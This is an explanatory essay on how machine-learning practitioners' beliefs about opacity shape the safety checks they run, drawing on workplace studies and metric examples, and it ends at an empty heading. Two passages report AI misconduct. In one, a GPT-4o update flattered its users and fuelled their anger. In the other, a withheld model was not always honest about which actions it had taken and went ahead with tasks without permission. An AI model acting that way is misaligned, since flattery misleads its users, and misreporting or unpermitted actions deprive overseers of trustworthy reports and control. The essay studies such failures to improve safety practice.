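# How machine-learning practitioners' beliefs about opacity shape the safety checks they run

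## Opacity, safety checks and how researchers study the people who build models

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer finds the rules in example data instead of engineers writing them. Practitioners, the people who build, test or maintain such systems, often cannot tell how or why a finished model produces a given output, a condition researchers call opacity. Companies routinely release opaque models, so someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough without being able to explain how it works. Since the late 2010s, researchers have studied how practitioners make that decision, which tests they trust and which they never run.

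OpenAI made one such decision in April 2025, when it launched an update to its language model GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what staff knew before the launch. The automated tests generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Some expert testers, who try each new model by hand in what staff call "vibe checks", reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' positive reactions. Within three days, staff could see that the model was validating people's doubts and fuelling their anger, and they began a full rollback on the fourth day.

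Even afterwards, the company's explanation was still tentative. Its "early assessment" was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly, and that a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check. This is a hypothesis about the model's training, and it does not trace any individual flattering answer through the model's workings.

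OpenAI later made the opposite decision. In September 2026 it chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the company held the model back because it was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to follow overall progress, and a poor result did not directly block a launch. By 2026 a decline in honesty could stop a release, whether or not anyone could explain the decline.

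### Why builders may not understand their own model

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It can be written as ŷ = f(x; θ), where x is the input (such as a loan application or a typed question), θ is the full set of parameters and ŷ is the output. Training a neural network, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, starts with roughly random values of θ. The computer runs the function on an example, measures how far ŷ is from the desired answer, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the engineers fix the values of θ, and the resulting function is the trained model. The engineers choose the examples, the general form of f and the measure of error, but they don't choose the individual parameter values, and no parameter is labeled with what it does.

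Language models go through further rounds of training. OpenAI says its staff take a model already trained on text, tune it on examples of ideal responses, and then have it write responses that a set of reward signals rates. Each update makes highly rated responses more likely. A practitioner who wants a more helpful model therefore adjusts the mix of signals and looks at how the model responds. The April 2025 update went wrong through this indirect process, when staff changed how responses were rated and training on those ratings changed the model.

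Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep some systems secret. Many people lack the technical skill to read a system even when they have access to it. The third source is specific to machine learning, which computes over enormous numbers of variables in a way that does not match how people reason, using a few meaningful factors at a time.

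Secrecy and lack of skill are mostly not obstacles for someone who trains a model from scratch, but the mismatch between the model and human reasoning remains, and expertise does little to reduce it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which builds on Burrell, points out that a person competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to in practice because it has too many connections and weights to go through. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) observe in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* that even decision trees and linear models, whose logic is open to inspection, become hard to follow once they have enough branches or variables.

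Many teams now build products on a model that another company trained, so secrecy is again a source of opacity. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners and describes application developers who have little insight into the design decisions inside the models they rely on. The makers of those models may have no access to the application's user data, so each side may lack information it needs from the other for a proper test.

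### Three things "explaining the model" can mean

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications, and a rejected applicant asks why. A data scientist can describe how the algorithm works in general. A random forest, for example, grows many decision trees on random samples of past loans and combines their votes. Every random forest works this way, so the description doesn't explain why this applicant was refused.

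An explanation of one output would identify which facts in this application lowered the score. Explanation tools are meant to provide this, usually by scoring how much each input contributed. They can do so without revealing the computation between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that internal computation. They try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what particular components detect or calculate and how they combine.

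People at work switch between these meanings. In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) studied a corporate data science team. When business colleagues wanted to know why the model had made a specific decision, the data scientists were willing to explain how their algorithms worked in principle. Hong and colleagues similarly distinguish global explanation, which shows the logic of a whole trained model, from local explanation, which covers a single case. They also cite the researcher Zachary Lipton's argument that "trust" in a model may mean anything from faith in its accuracy to a "low-level mechanistic understanding" of it. So a team can truthfully call its model explainable even if nobody on the team can explain a particular refusal.

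### The main safety checks

A safety check is any test, review or monitoring step that could reveal whether a model might cause harm. In most checks, someone supplies inputs and examines outputs, which doesn't require an explanation of how the model works internally. A project that ran all the common checks would run them in roughly the following order.

1. Held-out test: the team runs the model on examples it kept out of training and computes a metric, a rule that turns behaviour into a number, such as the share of correct answers.
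2. Test by subgroup: the team computes the metric separately for different groups of people, since a good average can hide a bad result for one of them.
3. Error analysis: someone reads through the wrong answers and looks for a pattern.
4. Explanation review: people who know the field look at the output of an explanation tool and judge whether the model relies on sensible inputs.
5. Red-teaming: testers deliberately try to provoke failures, for instance by writing prompts that coax out dangerous instructions.
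6. Pilot: a limited group uses the model under real conditions before everybody else does.
7. Monitoring: after release the team keeps watching inputs, outputs and complaints for signs that something has shifted.

Real projects loop back, merge steps and leave some out. For example, Deng and colleagues report that many participants in the early studies had never tested by subgroup, while many practitioners in studies published after 2023 describe established in-house procedures for it. One check also cannot replace another. The GPT-4o update did well on the automated tests and on the A/B test, a kind of pilot, but monitoring exposed the problem.

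### From belief to check

Which of the seven checks a team runs depends partly on tacit beliefs, which are assumptions that guide people's work but that they rarely state, such as "If users like it, it is good." Researchers have to infer these beliefs from practice. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much stays unstated. The researchers followed a team for 15 months as it built a model to sort citizens' proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform. From 43 project documents, they reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria that the model had to meet. The team had explicitly recorded 38 of them. It had recorded six of the 22 criteria for assessing the model and none of the 17 for judging whether the whole effort was worthwhile.

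Practitioners' beliefs can affect safety by shaping which questions seem worth asking. Those questions determine which checks they run, and the checks determine what counts as evidence when somebody has to decide. OpenAI's April 2025 release fits this reading, though the company does not describe it in these terms. A team that believes users' approval signals quality will ask whether users like the update, run an A/B test to find out, and give a positive result more weight than a few testers' feeling that they cannot quantify.

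According to the company's account, staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers there were working on related problems, but none of this had become part of the release process. Beliefs explain this less well, because knowing about a risk isn't enough to produce a check. Someone also needs the time and authority to add one, so incentives compete with beliefs as an explanation for what teams skip.

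The chain sometimes runs in reverse. One participant told Ferreira and colleagues that a ministry had agreed with the themes a quick prototype produced. From then on, the team's own models had to meet the standard set by the prototype's output. Elsewhere in the project, the team moved to a type of model it could score against reference labels, partly because automatically generated clusters were hard to score objectively.

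### What each research method can show

Few people can report an assumption they have never put into words, so it helps to watch them work. Ethnographers spend weeks or months among the people they study and record what they do. This is especially useful for studying safety checks because an observer can notice a check that never happened, which an interviewee has little reason to mention. Lee (2025), in *The practices and politics of machine learning*, advises ethnographers to look beyond whether a system is opaque or transparent and follow the everyday choices that go into it, such as which features of the world to feed the model. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher joined a team building a language-model product, with access to its daily meetings, chat channels and email, and could compare what members did with how they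 justified it.

Embedding a researcher at one site produces detailed data, whereas collecting data from many sites allows comparison but with less verification against actual work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes this trade-off in reporting on two doctoral students who worked shifts as analysts in a security operations centre, where staff watch for cyberattacks. Its subjects do not build models, but the trade-off is general. An embedded researcher also changes what people say. For Passi and Jackson's study, Samir Passi spent six months working as a data scientist at the company they studied. Fellow data scientists talked freely about their work and were surprised when he asked them to explain the obvious. Business staff, who saw him as one of the data scientists, softened their criticism with remarks like "your team did its best".

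Contextual inquiry takes hours instead of months. A participant does a realistic task and thinks aloud while a researcher watches, so the researcher can see a misreading of a chart or score as it happens. The setting is artificial, however, because the researcher often picks the task and there is no launch date. A similar method can directly test how well participants judge their own work. In *Privy* (2025), 24 practitioners thought aloud while writing privacy assessments for two product concepts, and 13 privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which of two tools had produced them. The researchers could then compare the participants' opinions of their own work with the experts' ratings.

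Interviews reach more workplaces than observation does and let researchers ask people for their reasons. Hong and colleagues considered participant observation but chose interviews for their reach, speaking to 22 people at 20 companies. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), also built on 22 interviews, argues that observation limits a researcher's view of the rationales and assumptions behind people's choices. This criticism applies to silent observation but less to embedded ethnography, in which researchers also ask questions; Passi and Jackson conducted more than 50 interviews during their fieldwork. A harder problem with interviews is that people may defend their employer or themselves. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of 14 practitioners in the European Union, used invented cases unrelated to the participants' own organisations to make them less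 defensive. Because the answers describe what participants would do in those cases, they are less direct evidence of what participants have done.

Researchers can use a survey to estimate how common a stated opinion is, provided the sample is sound, but a survey is a poor way to discover a belief that its writer had not thought of.

All the self-reported evidence is limited by the gap between what practitioners say and what they do. Deng and colleagues find that practitioners who recognise values such as fairness in principle do not always prioritise them in daily work. Written records are biased too. In the Brazilian project, the documents contained mostly technical metrics and functional checks, and only one criterion recorded a judgment by people who knew the subject. The documents alone would have suggested that metrics determined the team's decisions. From the six interviews, Ferreira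 and colleagues learned that acceptance had also depended on whether the themes made sense to domain experts and whether the model seemed politically "mature enough" to launch. The interviews also have a weakness, because the first author was an engineer on the team and was questioning colleagues about decisions he had taken part in.

Most of what is known comes from interviews with small groups. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, three used contextual inquiry and two used controlled experiments. The interview studies had 27 participants on average. Researchers often start by recruiting people they know, as Hong and colleagues did when they looked for people with experience of interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model works. Samples like these are good for finding out that a practice exists and how it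 works, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is across the profession.

Companies also decide which researchers can study their staff. Before Passi could begin, the firm's legal and human resources departments vetted the study's documents. The firm also kept the right to define which data the researchers could collect, though not how they analysed them. Such access is rare, especially at the laboratories that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, where the stakes may be highest. Deng and colleagues found that most studies up to August 2025 dealt with conventional predictive models, and they call for research inside frontier laboratories. Much of the public evidence from those laboratories resembles the account OpenAI published in May 2025, which is first-hand and detailed about the sequence of events but was written by the company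 whose decision is in question.

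## Trusting a model without understanding it

Many practitioners believe a model is fit for use if its results are reliable, even if nobody can explain how it produces them. This position is defensible, but it relies entirely on checking the results. If the checks leave out the cases the model gets wrong, the team has no understanding of the model to help it find those errors.

Passi and Jackson documented this belief in unusual detail. Passi worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017 at a US e-commerce and media group that the researchers call DeepNetwork. The group owned more than 100 companies, and a central team of eight to eleven people built models for them. The researchers searched the interviews and more than 400 pages of field notes for friction between data scientists and business staff. They describe two projects at length and consider them typical of the many others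 they saw. Their evidence comes from one company that used conventional predictive models, years before ChatGPT.

### The special-financing project

AutoServe, one of the group's subsidiaries, sold "leads" to car dealers and lenders. Each lead described a person who wanted a car loan but had a poor credit score, usually between 300 and 600, or little credit history. Dealers who received too many leads they couldn't finance were likely to stop buying. AutoServe therefore wanted a model to predict, before it sent out a lead, whether the person would get a loan.

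Max, the data scientist on the project (all names are pseudonyms), was suspicious of the data because more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month, and he didn't see why anyone with that income would need the loan. He wanted to fix the records before going further. The group's chief technology officer and Martin, the director of data science, stopped him, because people with good salaries may also have debts or a past bankruptcy. This check relied on knowledge of borrowing, not on understanding a model, and it kept a mistaken assumption out of the data.

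Credit scores caused more trouble. AutoServe's business analyst knew that two applicants with the same age, income and housing costs could have very different scores, and that a dealer might finance only one of them. But the company had score data for only about 100,000 of its roughly 1,000,000 leads. It had bought this data from outside agencies, which gave ranges instead of exact scores and drew the ranges differently. One agency might put a score of 490 in the range 476–525 and another in 451–500.

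The business side then offered a shortcut. Market analysis and company lore suggested that people with scores above 500 were very likely to get a loan. Max now only had to build a model that sorted leads into those above and below 500, instead of matching each lead with a suitable lender and reconciling all the ranges.

That left the many people in the 476–525 range, who could be on either side of the line. Max tried several ways of handling these leads, and each one lowered the model's score. He finally deleted them all, and the score reached 76%. He acknowledged that this was imperfect but thought it was a good way forward.

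AutoServe's staff saw the result in a slide presentation with some numbers and the name of a technique. Bart, a project manager there, felt that they had been asked only "do you like these numbers?" and not to evaluate the model. They didn't like the numbers. Max had used a neural network, and when he tried to explain it, he soon overwhelmed them with formulas. He couldn't say how the network reached its decisions on this data, and he considered such understanding "not that important". He told Passi that a child learns to answer "hi" with "hi", and we don't ask why.

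Martin held a more careful version of the same view. He wanted "implicit trust" that a model's outputs were correct, combined with "explicit verification" in a pilot. He could tell a client which algorithm a model used, its strengths and weaknesses, and how the team had validated it, but not why one customer had scored 0.9 and another 0.84. The pilot would show whether lenders found the leads any better, and if they didn't, he was willing to call the project a failure.

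AutoServe's staff refused to run even the pilot, and Max went back to work on the model. Passi and Jackson attribute the refusal to the missing explanation, though Bart's remark suggests that the disappointing score also contributed. In a project on customer cancellations at the same company, business analysts agreed to a pilot after seeing a list of the model's most important inputs and recognising several.

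AutoServe's staff wanted an explanation before they would allow the test, which Martin had offered as a substitute for one. Their caution was reasonable, since a pilot with bad leads could have lost them customers. But it left the project without the one check that would have measured what AutoServe wanted to know.

### What the 76% measured

Passi and Jackson define the figure as the share of leads that really were above 500 among all those the model placed above 500. The usual name for this metric is precision:

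precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

They describe 76% as better than the 50/50 of chance, but the chance level for precision depends on the data. If 70% of the tested leads were above 500, labelling every lead "above 500" would give 70% precision. Passi and Jackson do not report the share of tested leads above 500, so it is hard to say how much the network had learned.

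An invented example shows how much the deleted leads could matter. Suppose the model labels 500 of the remaining leads "above 500" and is right about 380 of them, so its precision is 380/500 = 76%. AutoServe then obtains exact credit scores for the deleted leads and puts those leads back in the data. The model labels 300 of them "above 500". Applicants with scores of 490 and 510 look much alike, so the model is right about only 165 of the 300, or 55%. Precision over all the leads is now (380 + 165)/(500 + 300) = 545/800, or about 68%.

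More generally, if a share *w* of the model's "above 500" labels goes to borderline leads, and a share *q* of those labels is right, then

precision = (1 − *w*) × 0.76 + *w* × *q*

In the example, *w* is 3/8 and *q* is 0.55. If borderline leads received half of the labels, precision would fall to about 66%. Only the set of people the model is applied to changes from case to case.

Max could not have done this calculation. When an agency recorded a score only as 476–525, nobody at AutoServe knew which side of 500 it was on, so he had no right answer to compare with the model's. That is a good reason to leave such leads out of the training data, but not to use the 76% as a guide to the model's performance on everyone, because people with scores near 500 would keep applying.

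The score had two other gaps. Max could test only on the roughly one-tenth of leads that had a recorded range, and leads from those agencies may have differed from the ones AutoServe collected itself. The test also measured whether the model could predict a credit band, which was only a stand-in for whether a lender would approve the loan. The "explicit verification" was therefore a test on the easier cases, while a pilot with real dealers could have covered both gaps and the borderline applicants.

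### Does accuracy require opacity?

DeepNetwork's data scientists also argued for doing without explanations on the grounds that there is a trade-off between understanding a model and getting good predictions from it. One of them said that complexity was the reason the models worked. On this view, a client who insists on an understandable model will get worse predictions.

The belief is common well beyond that company. Technology leaders have historically assumed that the easier an algorithm is to understand, the less accurate it will be, according to INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023). Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* also describes this trade-off as frequent, particularly for neural networks. Some philosophers take the trade-off as given and debate when it is worth making.

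In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim is mainly about structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or income). She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once it has been properly prepared. She criticises a widely copied chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and was not generated from data.

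When Rudin's team was predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms it ran on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and in its assumptions about the data, and trying again. The most accurate models at the end of this process were simple ones. Rudin also compares COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, with a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes. The two are about equally accurate, although COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs.

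If Rudin is right, the belief in a trade-off does practical harm, because people who expect an interpretable model to be worse don't try to build one. The special-financing data, with its columns for income, employment and housing costs, was the kind she has in mind. Passi and Jackson do not report that anyone compared Max's neural network with a simpler model. Such a comparison would have shown whether the network, whose opacity AutoServe's staff objected to, was any more accurate.

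Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They trained three types of opaque model and four types of interpretable model on two public datasets. One task was to predict which Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to inspect. The researchers assumed that the school and the assessors could each deal with only a quarter of cases, so they measured precision among the quarter that each model ranked highest, as well as overall accuracy.

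| Task | Metric | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students | Precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses | Precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Three of the four comparisons support Rudin, since the gaps in accuracy were below 0.01 before rounding. The fourth shows a real trade-off. With the best opaque model, assessors would visit about 70 more houses above the price line per 1,000 inspections than with the best interpretable one. This metric matters most to an office with a limited number of inspectors.

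The philosopher Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, states exactly when a trade-off exists. Let *H*<sub>A</sub> be the set of models whose error is within some tolerance ε of the best available model, and *H*<sub>C</sub> the set of models that meet a constraint such as being interpretable. Interpretability costs accuracy only if no model belongs to both sets:

*H*<sub>A</sub> ∩ *H*<sub>C</sub> = ∅

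In the housing task, suppose an office judges models by accuracy and will accept a loss of one percentage point. Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, is then both interpretable and accurate enough, so there is no trade-off. If the office instead judges by precision in the top quarter, with the same tolerance, none of the four interpretable types qualifies. A team therefore can't rely on a general belief about the trade-off to decide whether its own project faces one. It has to choose a metric and a tolerance and then train both kinds of model.

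Other evidence also suggests that transparent models are less accurate than opaque ones, but often only modestly. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) summarises an older comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, where the best opaque method beat the best transparent one by less than 5% in accuracy on average. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Her argument about data in tables does not apply to large language models, because their input is free text and a short list of rules could not realistically replace them.

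Fazelpour also argues that a model with a lower test score need not lead to worse decisions, because the outcome depends on how people use its predictions. One of Rudin's examples illustrates this. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to consider that themselves. Some may not know that it is missing, but with a transparent model they could see the gap and correct for it.

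However, choosing an interpretable type of model does not guarantee that its users will understand it. Bell and colleagues asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate to predict a model's output and name its most important input. On average, participants did no better with interpretable models than with opaque ones, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree picked the input at the top as the most important. The opaque model was a random forest, which had no higher precision than the decision tree in the housing task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people would have understood the model that had the seven-point advantage. It also tested people who would use a model's output, and their needs differ from those of engineers looking for its faults.

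### A hospital team that tested more because it could not explain

At Duke University Hospital, by contrast, developers saw their model's opacity as a reason to test it more rigorously. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) examines the team behind Sepsis Watch, a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Elish, an anthropologist, conducted about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation while the team prepared the tool for the emergency department. Team members described the model as "totally uninterpretable". They felt that because they could not prove how it worked, they had to be "even more rigorous" in proving that it did work.

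The team trained the model on 80% of its records of 51,697 hospital admissions over 18 months. It used the other 20% to test the model in several stages and compare it with rival methods, then tested the model again during a "silent period" before the planned launch. Afterwards, one of the project's leaders said the tests had shown only that the model could predict a first episode of sepsis in patients admitted to that hospital who had not yet moved to intensive care. Any other hospital or type of ward would need new tests. There was no comparable statement about which people Max's 76% applied to.

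Some of the difference comes from the disease. Doctors understand the causes of sepsis poorly and often diagnose it by instinct, so an opaque model was not replacing a well-understood method. The treatment is also the same regardless of how the sepsis developed. Treatment for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, depends on the cause, so a warning without a reason would be less useful.

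The Duke team also had different incentives. Elish describes a research institute that cared more about patient outcomes than profit and accepted that the tool might fail. Clinicians were wary of unvalidated technology, with good reason, since nurses had dismissed 63.4% of the alerts from an earlier warning system at Duke. The teams at Duke and DeepNetwork held much the same belief that they didn't need to understand a model, so that belief alone can't explain why one team tested so much more thoroughly.

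Personal trust mattered at both Duke and DeepNetwork. The Duke team involved doctors, nurses and IT staff from the beginning, but its technical lead said that no amount of building relationships would have helped if the model had performed worse than the alternatives in testing. At DeepNetwork, Passi and Jackson sometimes saw business staff assume, without checking, that results were correct because they trusted the person who presented them.

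Even a careful test on past patients can miss a danger that an understandable model would reveal. Elish retells a well-known case in which a model predicted that pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have denied them the care that made them less likely to die. Held-out records from the same hospitals would contain the same pattern, so the dangerous model could still pass the test.

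Elish's evidence covers the period before clinicians used Sepsis Watch. It shows how a team can respond to opacity with more testing, but not whether that testing was enough to protect patients.

### Checking by looking at the output

Researchers who build computer-vision models can often see a mistake, which gives them an advantage over Max. For *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) spent a month at a leading American university laboratory and followed several other groups through meetings, interviews and their shared code. The researchers watched graphs of the model's error during training, removed components of the model one at a time to see what changed, and turned its output into images that the group could inspect together. One of them said such experiments help you understand what the black box does, "but not necessarily why it works".

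In one meeting, a researcher noticed that a model meant to reconstruct a scene had turned one building into two, and the group discussed whether the data or the model's design was to blame. In another, someone asked whether a snake-like movement in an animation came from the training data or was something new the model had generated. The presenter replied that they had written the movement by hand, and added, "I didn't check if it was in the training data". Engdahl regards this way of working as ordinary science, in which people learn about things they can only partly observe. This is a convincing account of research, where the aim is to get a model working and mistakes do little harm. A product team that worked this way would still need to ask who gets hurt by the mistakes it doesn't notice.

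Many laboratories start from a model that somebody else trained. A senior researcher told Engdahl that training one from scratch is "something that almost no one does anymore". He and his group advised a biologist who had adapted a general object-detection model to follow individual seabirds on camera. The original training images had not included the species, so the biologist's team collected and labelled new ones. In the resulting video, the biologist saw that the model swapped the birds' identities whenever they huddled together. The group could not fix this by changing the model's internals. Someone noticed that birds returning from the sea have warm feet, so they agreed to add a heat-sensing camera at one station and train a new model on its data.

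The biologist could find the error because he knew the birds and could watch the footage. Loan applications don't allow this kind of check. A misjudged applicant looks like any other row in a table, and the mistake becomes visible only when a lender makes a decision.

Another of Engdahl's cases shows that a model can pass its tests and still be hard to monitor. A company developed a system that marks organs and tumours on scans to help doctors plan radiation treatment. The system passed its technical evaluations, but hospitals would not send patient data to an outside server, so the company installed machines at the hospitals. Some hospitals in Asia also restricted internet access, so the company could not fix a newly discovered flaw remotely and resorted to delivering updates on external disks.

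*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews about AI coding tools with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who use models rather than build them. They decided whether to use AI for a task mainly by whether they could check the result, and less by how hard the task was or how soon it was due. One engineer said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." Participants tended to delegate page layouts, routine database operations and automated tests. They avoided using AI for system architecture and for business rules, which depend on knowing the company.

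This rule is stricter than Martin's. He asked clients to trust the model first and verify it later, whereas these developers said they would not use an answer they could not judge. Two of them described breaking the rule. One had AI connect an application to Google Maps, which he did not know how to do, and was still uneasy after a colleague reviewed the code. The other let AI write a business rule for a financial project that he had not mastered himself. The client found the error, and the team had to roll back operations. The second developer was one of three who said their deadlines were already set on the assumption that they would use AI, so pressure from the employer may have mattered as much as his own judgment.

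These self-reports may overstate how carefully the participants review code. Nearly all of them thought that AI makes developers dependent, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them. Most also said that they learn less deeply when AI supplies the answer. Bastos and Ribeiro see a paradox here, because developers used to learn to judge code by writing it. Developers who delegate only the code they can check may therefore become less able to check it after some years.

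## How a score comes to count as good enough

AutoServe's staff refused to pilot a model that scored 76%. At around the same time, analysts at another DeepNetwork subsidiary agreed to a pilot using results from models that scored about 20% and 30%. The two tasks were too different to compare the scores directly, but a score alone doesn't decide whether a pilot goes ahead. People first choose what to measure and which data to test on. They also decide how high the score must be and how to interpret a low one, and they can change any of these decisions after seeing the result.

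### Choosing the metric

The second subsidiary, DeltaTribe, sold online customer-management services to thousands of clients, such as dental and veterinary practices. It wanted to predict churn, or which customers would cancel. Passi and Jackson describe two models, one built by David and the other by Max. David used two years of monthly records of each customer's subscription and settings. Max used records of customers' activity on the platform, which had no history because each day's data overwrote the previous day's. Both believed that more data was better, yet David's model scored about 20% and Max's about 30%.

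The team called these scores accuracy, but they were precision, the share of customers flagged as likely to leave who do leave. Accuracy usually means the share of all customers that a model classifies correctly, and that figure could have been much higher. If 5% of customers leave, a model that predicts nobody will leave is 95% accurate but useless for finding the customers who will.

Daniel, the data science team's project manager, complained that business staff misread a single percentage as the model's confidence in each prediction. He pointed out that a prediction can turn out in four ways. A customer whom the model flags may leave (a true positive, TP) or stay (a false positive, FP). A customer whom it doesn't flag may stay (a true negative, TN) or leave (a false negative, FN). In this notation, precision is TP / (TP + FP). Two other common metrics combine the counts differently:

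recall = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of departing customers whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of staying customers whom it does not flag.

Jasper, DeltaTribe's chief technology officer, wanted high recall first. He said it would be "gold" if his staff contacted 2,700 customers a month and all 500 likely leavers were among them, even though precision would be only 18.5%. A list of 1,000 that still contained all 500 would be better, with a precision of 50%, but he didn't want to "optimize too soon". These figures were hypothetical, and neither model had achieved them.

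The data scientists instead tuned their models for specificity, so that DeltaTribe would not waste effort on healthy customers. They thought this would serve both of Jasper's goals. However, because most customers stay, specificity can be very high even when recall is poor. The table below shows Jasper's two lists and an invented third list with the same precision as Max's model, using an invented total of 10,000 customers.

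| Customers contacted | Leavers among them | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 500 | 18.5% | 100% | 76.8% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% | 94.7% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 12% | 98.5% |

The third list has the highest specificity but misses 440 of the 500 leavers. Jasper cared most about recall, which Passi and Jackson do not give for the real models.

The same problem arises in safety work. A filter for dangerous requests can have high precision, so that it rarely blocks an innocent user, and still let most dangerous requests through. A team that reports only precision won't see this.

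Teams do not always choose their metrics freely. *The Politics of Machine-Learning Evaluation* (Hansen and Luitse, 2024) points out that the competition website Kaggle provides a pre-specified list of metrics for the contests it hosts, and that popular software frameworks also shape how developers evaluate their models. Some groups deliberately look beyond standard metrics. *Beyond Accuracy* (Data Culture Group, 2026) describes an attempt to evaluate a classifier, built in collaboration with the US nonprofit Pregnancy Justice, using "contextual metrics" and discussion as well as precision and recall.

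### Choosing the test data

A model's score also depends on the slice of data a team tests it on. Data scientists at the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, build recommender systems, which predict what each person will want to read, watch or hear. In December 2023 they showed editors a mock-up of their first attempt at recommending video programmes based on people's audio listening. They had used a month of listening data from October and the programmes available on 31 October. The mock-up was full of ghosts and vampires, and the team came to call this slice the Halloween dataset.

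The season made the slice unusual, so results on it were a poor guide to the rest of the year. It was also slightly out of date after only five weeks, because the catalogue had changed and editors found it harder to relate the recommendations to what the BBC was offering. The team had reused one fixed slice for almost two years so that it could compare each new model with earlier ones, but that slice had become stale. The data scientists were working on a way to rebuild the same kind of slice for a new period before each experiment. They also planned to test on seven days of viewing, since people watch different things on Sundays.

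These were sound statistical concerns, but they did not cover the BBC's aim that minority audiences should feel represented. Editors judged the recommendations with a tool that displayed one person's past 30 days of listening and viewing beside each model's suggestions, so they had to infer from individual examples how a whole group would fare. One technical manager wanted to slice the data by age or something similar. That would have been easy, but displaying the results required a new tool, and the BBC had other priorities for its technical staff. Limited resources explain the missing subgroup test here better than anyone's beliefs about the model do.

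Recommenders have a further problem that no choice of slice can solve. Past data contain only what people found with the help of the old system, so a new model gets credit for predicting those choices but not for suggesting something better that people never saw.

### Setting the threshold

A/B tests on live users partly avoid this problem. Hansen and colleagues did ethnographic fieldwork with the BBC's Recommendations Team to study how it decided a system was "good enough" to deploy. The team first used several metrics and qualitative evaluations to set provisional thresholds, then ran A/B tests to establish whether one of the systems was good enough. The A/B scores did not settle the question, because the team readjusted the thresholds to balance different values and constraints, some arising from competing objectives within the BBC and some from its data and technical infrastructure. Hansen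 and colleagues conclude that finding the "right" threshold is a political endeavour, even though the criteria look objective.

A decision can be political without being improper. The BBC's mission is to inform and educate as well as entertain, and in *Recommenders with Values* its developers describe recommendations as "in effect editorial choices at scale". If a system raises viewing figures but narrows what people see, someone has to decide how much narrowing is acceptable for a given rise in viewing. Hansen and Luitse also cite a news recommender that editors decided not to deploy because they felt a need to protect the public interest, not simply because of inaccurate predictions.

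When a team can estimate costs and benefits, it can derive a threshold instead of negotiating one. Suppose that a call to a customer costs *c*, that keeping a customer who would have left is worth *V*, and that a call changes the mind of a share *s* of those about to leave. Calling someone who has a probability *p* of leaving pays off if *p* × *s* × *V* is greater than *c*. The threshold is therefore

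*p*\* = *c* / (*s* × *V*)

If a call costs $20, a retained customer is worth $1,000 and one call in ten succeeds, the threshold is 20/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.2. With these invented figures, DeltaTribe would make money from a list with 30% precision and break even on one with 20%. If calls were cheaper or customers more valuable, it would make money from both. A score that looks low may therefore be good enough, but somebody has to do the calculation. That is harder for a broadcaster, which must put a value on people seeing their own community represented.

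### Reinterpreting a low score

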